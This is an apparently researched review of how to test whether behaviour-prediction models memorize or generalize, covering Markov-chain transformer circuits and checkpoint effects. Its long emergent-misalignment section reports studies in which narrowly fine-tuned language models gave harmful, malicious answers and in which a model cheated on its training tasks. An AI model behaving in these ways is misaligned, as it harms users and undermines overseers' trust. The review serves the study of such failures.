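With 100,000 examples, the policy trained on one action per situation also learned all four kinds, and it almost never reproduced a stored action. These policies therefore seem to look up actions when data are scarce, and can go beyond that when they have enough. But recording more actions per situation may not always be enough. The policies of Zhang and colleagues had many demonstrations in both directions from the same starting position and still kept only one direction.

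Records of human behaviour have the same gap, because a person faces each exact history only once. If two players each choose between two actions, there are 16 possible histories after two rounds. Many players will share a history, and we can see how their next moves vary. After 20 rounds there are about a trillion possible histories, and most of those recorded will be unique. A behaviour predictor trained on too few players could learn a single continuation for each long history, as the robots did.

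A model can also lose behaviours while its average result improves. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measured this by running a policy $k$ times from each starting situation $c$ and counting the situations in which at least one run succeeded. If $q(c)$ is the chance that a single run succeeds, the expected share is

$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_c\big[1-(1-q(c))^k\big]$$

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time from each of two starting situations. After more training, it always succeeds from the first and succeeds 10% of the time from the second. Its average success rises from 50% to 55%, but the share of situations solved at least once in ten runs falls from 99.9% to 83%. In simulated robot tasks, Sun and colleagues found that average success often kept improving after the share solved at least once in many runs had started to fall. Earlier versions with the same average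 but a higher share also did better after further training. Someone testing a behaviour predictor can similarly count how many of the known types the model can still produce from the same starting record, as well as measuring its average loss.

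## Checking what a pretrained model had already seen

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a language model on records of cooperators and defectors, and the model then correctly predicts a reciprocator. This would be good evidence of generalization if the model had been trained from scratch on those two types. But a language model's pretraining data include much of the web, where people have long discussed reciprocators under the name "tit for tat", so the fine-tuning may only have prompted the model to use a description it already had.

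The tester therefore can't use the fine-tuning data alone to decide which behaviours fall inside a pretrained model's training data. The model was also trained on its pretraining text and in the later training that turned it into an assistant, and the tester can usually inspect neither. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

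### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a coding request with insecure code, and the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that, of the models Betley's team tested, GPT-4o and the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most strongly.

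Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for teaching. The code was almost the same in the teaching version, so the code alone can't explain the harmful answers. The teaching requests changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

Nadaf used the same eight questions on another model, as did Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. The judges that scored the answers differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

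| Model | Harmful fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Control data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% | Same code, for teaching | Few |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Insecure code | 1.8–5.2% | Same code, for teaching | 4.5–8.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful medical advice | 35.0% | Good medical advice | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful medical advice | 27.5% | Good medical advice | 0.0% |
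| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful medical advice | 22.9% | Good medical advice | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful medical advice | 20.7% | Good medical advice | 0.0% |

The effect of bad advice is large and consistent. The result of the teaching control is less certain, because in Qwen2.5 14B the teaching version did at least as much harm as the original. Nadaf found a difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but it was only about 7% as large as the push towards misalignment that both versions shared.

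### A harmful character in the model beforehand

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. The most influential one responds to web text quoting morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

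Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains very little information about how to be harmful in general, which suggests that the model already had a representation of such behaviour. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain the result of the teaching control, since someone who writes insecure code for a class need not be malicious. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out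 that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will explain everything the model does.

The strongest causal evidence comes from Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran identical answers through the model under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf used these differences to define a small, fixed set of directions. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

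However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The removal may have prevented the model from acting as any kind of bad adviser, in which case it had no narrow behaviour to generalise from. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf took the directions from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so this experiment can't show that they came from pretraining.

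In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) partly fill that gap with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published pretraining checkpoints. They could extract a direction for an "evil" character after only 0.22% of pretraining, and adding that early direction to the finished assistant still made its answers more evil. The character may have formed sooner, because their method only works once a model can write coherent text. They did not fine-tune these models on narrow bad data, so the link to emergent misalignment is indirect.

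Drake and Eberstadt also report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) that a persona direction causes the effect in Qwen2.5 models. But according to Nadaf, when they pushed a model away from this direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. The result comes from one run, but it is a reason not to assume that pushing a model along this direction changes misalignment predictably.

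Giordani's title offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

### A narrow lesson or a known character

Emergent misalignment may be extrapolation from a narrow lesson, in which the model learns to give harmful answers to coding requests and the change spreads to other requests according to how similar they are to the coding ones. Alternatively, the model may be selecting a character it had already learned in pretraining. On this reading, the fine-tuning data are evidence about who is speaking, and the model selects a harmful character because it fits that evidence.

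Extrapolation predicts that misalignment on untrained questions fades with distance from the fine-tuning data. Simple selection predicts that the model will answer these questions as it would if told to play the character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence against simple selection in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set.

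That figure probably overstates the correlation somewhat, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the network layer with the best correlation. In three of the four data sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. But this wasn't true of the insecure code data set, where the correlation was also strong.

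Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of getting harmful answers from the original models by prompting alone. They used four models and a broader set of prompts:

| Source of the harmful behaviour | Average correlation with distance | Range over four models | Average harm score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 28 |
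| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 | 50 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 | 17 |

Only fine-tuning showed a consistent decline with distance, so the fine-tuned models had not simply switched to the character that the instruction brings out. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, also found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave ratings crowded near the top of the scale, unlike the original models when they played toxic characters.

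The form of the request matters too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice data as code, or code data as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task, so a tester who varied only the topic would overestimate how general the effect is.

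Nadaf's results seem to conflict with this, because three separately fine-tuned models changed in nearly the same direction (similarity 0.90). But all three had been trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found high similarity among models trained on advice or ordinary chat. The similarity between models trained on advice and models trained on insecure code was close to zero in most of their comparisons. In one test, they removed the misalignment direction of an insecure-code model from a model trained on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. The evidence for a single shared harmful character is therefore much stronger for advice than for code.

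Training mixtures give a second prediction. Suppose a careful programmer writes insecure code 5% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time, and a share $f$ of the fine-tuning examples is insecure. If the model has to select one of the two, each example changes the log odds for the malicious programmer by an average of

$$f\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05}+(1-f)\ln\frac{0.10}{0.95}$$

This is positive when $f$ is above about 44%. Over thousands of examples, even a small tilt is enough to determine the outcome, so if the model is selecting, misalignment should change abruptly near that point, like the memorizing predictor's switch between two types. If the model is extrapolating, misalignment should grow more gradually as $f$ rises.

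With 6,000 examples in each mixture, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 75% of the code was insecure, and once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. Selection can account for this difference, because insecure code is presumably a more common honest mistake than dangerous health advice. If careful programmers write insecure code 30% of the time, the tipping point moves to 64%. But selection can fit almost any threshold, which makes it hard to refute. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, far below the share at which the misalignment score rose above zero. A score that counts only clearly malicious answers could make a gradual change look like a threshold, so a decisive test would need a graded score and smaller steps in the share of bad data.

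Changes to pretraining should separate the readings more clearly. If the model selects a known character, removing that character from the pretraining data should weaken the effect, and so should changing what the narrow behaviour implies about a character. If the model extrapolates, these changes should make little difference as long as it can still learn the narrow task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a test of the second change by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. When they used pretraining-style documents to break the link between cheating and bad behaviour, the broad misalignment disappeared. This is hard to explain unless the spread from cheating to broad misalignment depends on what the model has learned about the kind of character who cheats.

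Both readings can be partly right. The harmful content probably comes mostly from pretraining, while the fine-tuning data influence which requests bring it out. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. If the attachment is strongest for requests like those in the fine-tuning data, misalignment would fade as requests became less like those data, even though the character came from pretraining. On this view, a harmful answer to an unrelated question is weak evidence that a model can extrapolate a behaviour.

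### Scoring the base model

The easiest control is to run the same test on the model before fine-tuning, as Binz and colleagues did when they compared Centaur with Llama. If that model already passes, the behaviour didn't come from fine-tuning.

If the starting model fails to show a behaviour, that is less informative than if it succeeds. Nadaf's starting model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so its true rate was probably below 0.75%, if we treat the answers as independent. But a different prompt might have produced such answers. In the four models that Li and colleagues prompted, an instruction to be evil produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did. The tester should therefore also score the starting model with a description of the behaviour in the prompt, and with a few examples of it. If the developer has released the version from before assistant training, that version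 is worth testing too, because assistant training can hide what the model learned earlier.

For a predictor of players, the tester can describe the reciprocator's rule in the base model's prompt and measure the model's loss on the reciprocator's records. If this brings the loss close to the fine-tuned model's, the base model could already use the rule, and fine-tuning may only have taught it when to do so. If the loss stays high, the base model may be unable to use the rule, or the prompt may be poor.

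A model's internal activity can reveal more than its answers, but it is harder to interpret. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how aligned a model's answers to different questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only its internal activity on those questions before the fine-tuning. This worked even with activity from the pretrained model, before assistant training. The activity may reflect how much room a question leaves for a harmful answer, so the result doesn't prove that the harmful behaviour was already there. Askin and colleagues found that a judge's estimate of how much room a question leaves, made from the question alone, also predicted misalignment.

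### Searching the pretraining data

If the pretraining data are public, the tester can search them for the behaviour. An exact text search finds copies but misses paraphrases and stories that show the behaviour without naming it. To search by meaning instead, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through four open models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the features that cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

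They then tested whether such documents can cause the effect. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of the human-written text never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another model wrote from the same documents reached 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random documents, the rate was 4.0%. The content therefore matters, but so does the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style.

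A match shows that the pretraining data may have covered the behaviour. It doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from the matching document, and the documents searched here came from an open collection that only stands in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. Finding no match proves even less. If a random sample of a million documents contains no example, the full collection could still contain about three per million, which is 3,000 documents in a collection of a billion.

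### Inventing a behaviour

A behaviour invented after the model's data cut-off can't be in its pretraining data, but it may closely resemble one that is. A bot published last month, for example, may be a small variation on tit for tat. Drawing the rule at random is safer. If a player's next move depends on what both players did in the last three rounds, there are 64 possible histories and $2^{64}$ possible rules, about 18 billion billion. A rule drawn from these is almost certainly not in any document. The tester can fine-tune the model on some of these rules and hold out others.

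Success on the held-out rules can't come from recalling those particular behaviours, but pretraining may still have helped by teaching the model to track patterns in sequences of any kind. Failure doesn't show that the model can't generalize to a new kind of person, because random rules lack the regularities that make human behaviour predictable.

Askin and colleagues invented both the behaviours and the pretraining data. Each task used meaningless symbols and had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They pretrained a small transformer on a mixture of both answers, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. The misaligned answer spread to other domains, so the effect can occur without villains or any harmful text in the pretraining data.

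But the model had seen the misaligned answers in pretraining, so it could still have been selecting something it knew. As the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other domains roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. That range doesn't include a model with no earlier exposure, which would be the most useful comparison.

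### Training a matched model from scratch

The most direct control is to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data contain the behaviour, then fine-tune and test both in the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They removed text about AI systems and hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data, from one model's data and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. Before any assistant training, this model chose the misaligned option in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

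All the models still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the filtered one, so emergent misalignment doesn't need much text about rogue AI. But the filter left in human villains, criminals and sarcastic advice, which the toxic persona features respond to. The result is therefore evidence against fine-tuning selecting an evil AI character, but it could still be selecting some other harmful character. Removing every description of bad people would also remove much of history and fiction, and a model trained on the rest would differ in many other ways.

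Each of these models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip used to train large models, so few testers can repeat the experiment at that size. A tester can run a smaller version with simulated players by pretraining two networks on records of many types of player, replacing every reciprocator in one set with more records of the other types. Both networks are then fine-tuned on cooperators and defectors. If only the network that saw reciprocators in pretraining can predict them, its success depended on that exposure. If both succeed, reciprocators weren't needed in pretraining, though the other types may still have contained the parts of the reciprocators' rule. A small network's failure is also weak evidence about a large language model, which might be able to work out the rule without having seen it.

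## Looking inside the model and across training

Two models can make nearly the same forecasts by different methods, as the memorizing and generalizing predictors do on a long record of the 90% player. A tester can tell them apart using players for whom their forecasts differ, but can test only a limited number of players. Finding out how a model computes its forecasts gives some idea of what it will forecast for the rest.

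The method can also change while the model trains. A test normally uses one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and an earlier or later checkpoint might give the opposite result. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied both problems together in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

### Four ways to predict the next state

They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, as if a player chose each action based only on the previous one. Each chain had ten states and a fixed table of transition probabilities, drawn at random before training. They then tested the transformer on new sequences from those chains and on sequences from new chains drawn the same way.

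They compared its forecasts with the four ideal predictors mentioned earlier: two that generalize and two that memorize, with one of each using single states and the other using pairs of neighbouring states. If the current state has occurred $n$ times before and state $\tau$ came next $m_\tau$ times, the pair-based generalizing predictor gives $\tau$ a probability of

$$\frac{m_\tau + 1}{n + 10}$$

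Both memorizing predictors infer which of the $K$ trained chains produced the record, one from single states and the other from pairs of states, and then look up that chain's transition table.

A case with two actions shows how they differ. Suppose both training players cooperate half the time overall, but one repeats their last action 90% of the time and the other switches 90% of the time. These are the forecasts, after a long record, that a player will repeat:

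| Predictor | Player who repeats 90% of the time | New player who repeats 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, single states | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generalizing, pairs | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Memorizing, single states | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memorizing, pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The single-state memorizing predictor doesn't distinguish between the two training players, so it averages 90% and 10%. The pair-based predictors give the same predictions for the familiar player and differ only on the new one.

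### A copying circuit and a recognition circuit

Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph to find out which parts of it mattered. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes the information at each position. The edges are the signals that one block sends to a later one. The researchers recorded every signal in a normal run, then replaced one signal at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the forecast changed. An average signal has a typical size but carries no information about the particular sequence, so if the forecast barely changed, the model wasn't using that edge. With minor changes, transformers restricted to the edges they did use kept much of their performance.

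The pair-based generalizing strategy uses a copying circuit, which researchers call an induction head:

1. The first attention layer adds to each position a note of the state just before it.
2. The second attention layer looks for positions whose note matches the current state.
3. It averages the states at those positions, which are the ones that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

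In the record A B C A D A B C A, for example, the current state is A, and B, D and B followed the earlier A's. The circuit therefore favours B over D by two to one. It doesn't depend on which chain produced the record, so it works equally well on new chains.

The pair-based memorizing strategy uses a different circuit. The first layer turns each neighbouring pair of states into a code $\lambda$, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole record, and the last feed-forward network combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to produce a forecast:

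$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ identifies the chain, and $\psi$ retrieves its transitions. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by taking $\varphi$ from a sequence from one chain and inserting it while the transformer processed a sequence from another. The forecasts then followed the first chain's transition table.

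This swap shows that the forecast depends on $\varphi$, but not what $\varphi$ contains. It might hold a label for the chain or the chain's transition frequencies, and a model with the frequencies could generalize. Gibson and colleagues therefore trained linear decoders to read either quantity from $\varphi$, and the results suggest that it mostly encodes which chain is likely. However, a simplified version of the same circuit did learn to generalize when trained on enough chains. Finding a recognition circuit therefore doesn't prove that a model is memorizing, and the tester still has to try new types.

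### Two thresholds in the number of types

Every transformer began with the single-state generalizing strategy. What came next depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in training | What followed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizing, first from single states and gradually from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Pair-based generalizing, then a return to memorizing |
| More than about 7,000 | Pair-based generalizing, apparently for good |

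A tester could therefore draw three different conclusions from one training run in the middle range. An early checkpoint would seem unable to use transitions at all, a later one would generalize almost perfectly, and the last would fail on new chains. The model also switches to pair-based generalization abruptly, after a long stretch in which the loss hardly moves, so a flat loss curve doesn't mean the model has finished learning.

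Near the lower threshold, even the random starting weights can determine the result. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 transformers on the same 94 chains, some formed the copying circuit fairly early, while others still had not after 50,000 training steps.

They explain the lower threshold as a race between two circuits. The copying circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever circuit improves the forecasts first gets most of the later weight updates, and the other stalls. To test this, they slowed the learning of the copying circuit without changing what the transformer could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. They also sped up memorizing by giving the transformer the identity of the chain it was reading, and the threshold rose about tenfold. A tester therefore can't apply the figure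 of 94 to another model, because it depends on the network and how it was trained.

The upper threshold is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the transformer kept generalizing before its training loss fell below what any generalizing predictor could achieve. With $K$ chains, that time grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, so it would be 36 times longer with 6,000 chains than with 1,000. A second estimate, from the share of chains the transformer had memorized, put the threshold at about 5,000. The limit seems to come from the network's capacity to store and recall transition tables. In the stripped-down recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final feed-forward network lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold.

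A rise and fall in generalization doesn't by itself show that two circuits are competing. Turnbull and Simon saw the same pattern in a network with fixed random features, which can't form new circuits. Its error on new regression tasks fell over roughly the first million training samples and rose after about ten million. For the Markov chains, the evidence for competition comes from the traced circuits and the two experiments that shifted the threshold.

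### Why generalizing can come first

The urn setting, which Cagnetta and Christensen call a topic model, makes it possible to calculate a similar order of learning. In their terms, each of the $D$ urns is a topic, and the $T$ draws from it are the words of a document. ($K$ is now the number of different words, not of chains.) The generalizing rule turns $K$ word counts into $K$ probabilities, so a learner that starts with no knowledge of the rule has about $K^2$ numbers to estimate, compared with about $DK$ for memorizing every topic. The two solutions become learnable at roughly

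$$N_{\text{gen}} \approx \frac{K^2}{2TG}, \qquad N_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{DK}{T}$$

training documents, where $G$ is how much the generalizing rule improves on uniform guessing, in nats per word. Generalizing therefore comes first when $D$ is well above $K/(2G)$.

With 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, $G$ is about 0.23. Generalizing then becomes possible at around 17 documents, while memorizing needs many more than 128. For players with two actions and games of 100 rounds, $K/(2G)$ is about six, so the formula gives no reason to expect a generalizing stage in a model trained on only the 10% and 90% players.

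Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a model will lose the generalizing rule as its training data grow, unless something limits its size or training time. This is compatible with the upper threshold for Markov chains, where limited capacity would preserve the generalizing rule.

They also object to the word "memorizing", because the model that emerges late has stored the topics rather than the training documents, and it predicts new documents on those topics very well. They count this as a form of generalization and call the model "specialised". The objection is fair, and it matters for diagnosis because a model that had stored individual games would fail on a new game by the familiar 90% player, while a memorizing predictor in the sense used here fails only when the player's type is new.

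### One network can use both methods

Yan and colleagues found both methods in the same small transformers. Three common types made up 90% of the training data, and many rare types shared the rest. When the researchers suppressed the activity that represents the common types, the transformers lost at least 84% of the gain from reading a common type's record, but at most 13% of the gain on new types. Suppressing a separate set of directions, found by optimization, removed 85% to nearly 100% of the gain on new types and at most 4% of the gain on common ones. Suppressing random directions had little effect on either. A model can therefore recognise some players and work out others from scratch, and a single score for how close it is to memorizing, such as the relative distance, would hide this.

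In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (2022), Ostrow, Yang and Seo had already compared a network's internal states on familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. Their recurrent network chose its own moves in matching pennies instead of forecasting someone else's. They trained it against 310 simple programs of three kinds, then tested it against 193 programs of other kinds. It beat the new programs about as often as networks trained specifically on each kind did.

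To get one internal state per opponent, they let the network play 50 rounds, fed it short sequences of moves and results, and averaged its activity so that the most recent rounds had little influence. They then classified each unfamiliar opponent by its state. A state close to that of a trained opponent counted as template matching, one close to the state for the best-fitting member of a trained family counted as interpolation, and one far from both counted as extrapolation. They classified 129 of the 193 opponents as template matching and 42 as extrapolation, which leaves at most 22 for interpolation. Most of the network's apparent success on new opponents may therefore have come from treating them as opponents it had met in training.

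The labels are less certain than the counts make them seem. Ostrow and colleagues chose the distance cut-off by hand, although they report that their later results didn't depend on its exact value. "Extrapolation" only means that neither of the other explanations fitted. They showed that the internal state matters by moving it from one trained opponent's region to another's, which reduced the network's winnings to chance. But they tested this only with trained opponents, so the result doesn't confirm how the network handled the new ones.

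### Evidence from larger models

No published study appears to have traced a memorizing and a generalizing circuit in a large language model and followed how one replaced the other during training. Yan and colleagues saw a similar separation between familiar and unnatural tasks in nearly all of 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they didn't intervene on it.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the most detailed circuit evidence. It studies three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About 20 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) attach each sentence's class to its label. About 90 later heads find the labels whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy them. This resembles the copying circuit for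 Markov chains, except that it matches by meaning rather than by identical state.

No model could have memorized what "foo" means in a particular prompt, so these experiments don't compare memorizing with generalizing. The closest comparison is a version that used real words as labels, sometimes swapped so that the examples contradicted the words' meanings. About half of the models' preference for the right label depended on the examples and about half on the words' meanings, and the circuit didn't carry the half that depended on meanings.

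Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, provide the strongest evidence that a large model's results can depend on which checkpoint is tested. In one test, they gave models arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The open model OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

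Fine-tuning on insecure code was just as unpredictable. It made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, so emergent misalignment results from a single checkpoint may not hold for the same model after a few more days of training. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, but they didn't trace any circuits. The repeated jumps in both directions look different from the single return to memorizing in the Markov-chain experiments, and may have another cause.

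### Testing checkpoints and mechanisms

A tester who controls the training should save checkpoints throughout, for instance at every doubling of the number of steps, and score each on both familiar and new types. In a large model, testing a few neighbouring checkpoints also helps, since doublings would miss jumps like those in OLMo3-32B. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss on familiar types favours memorizing. When Cagnetta and Christensen chose checkpoints that way, the loss on new topics rose once there were enough data to memorize, but it didn't rise when they chose by the loss on new topics. A tester who chooses by the loss on new types needs further new types for the final score, because the first ones were already used to choose the checkpoint.

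The number of training types should vary too, as it did in the sphere experiment, and so should the amount of data for each type. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, adding rare types left less data for each one, and the transformers switched from recognising types to working them out. When the researchers kept the data per type constant, the switch did not occur within the range they could test. Someone who increases types and records in proportion could therefore conclude that variety makes no difference. Each setting also needs several training runs, because near a threshold a single run may land on either side.

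If internal activity suggests a mechanism, the tester should change that activity and check that the forecasts change as the mechanism implies. The control is an equal change to random parts of the same layers. If the tester replaces activity, the replacement must come from similar inputs. When Gao and Gao kept only the attention heads in their circuit and replaced the others' output with averages from ordinary text, the models did no better than with random heads. With averages from matching prompts, a slightly larger set of heads preserved about 60% of the preference for the right label, so a tester who had used only ordinary text would have wrongly rejected the circuit.
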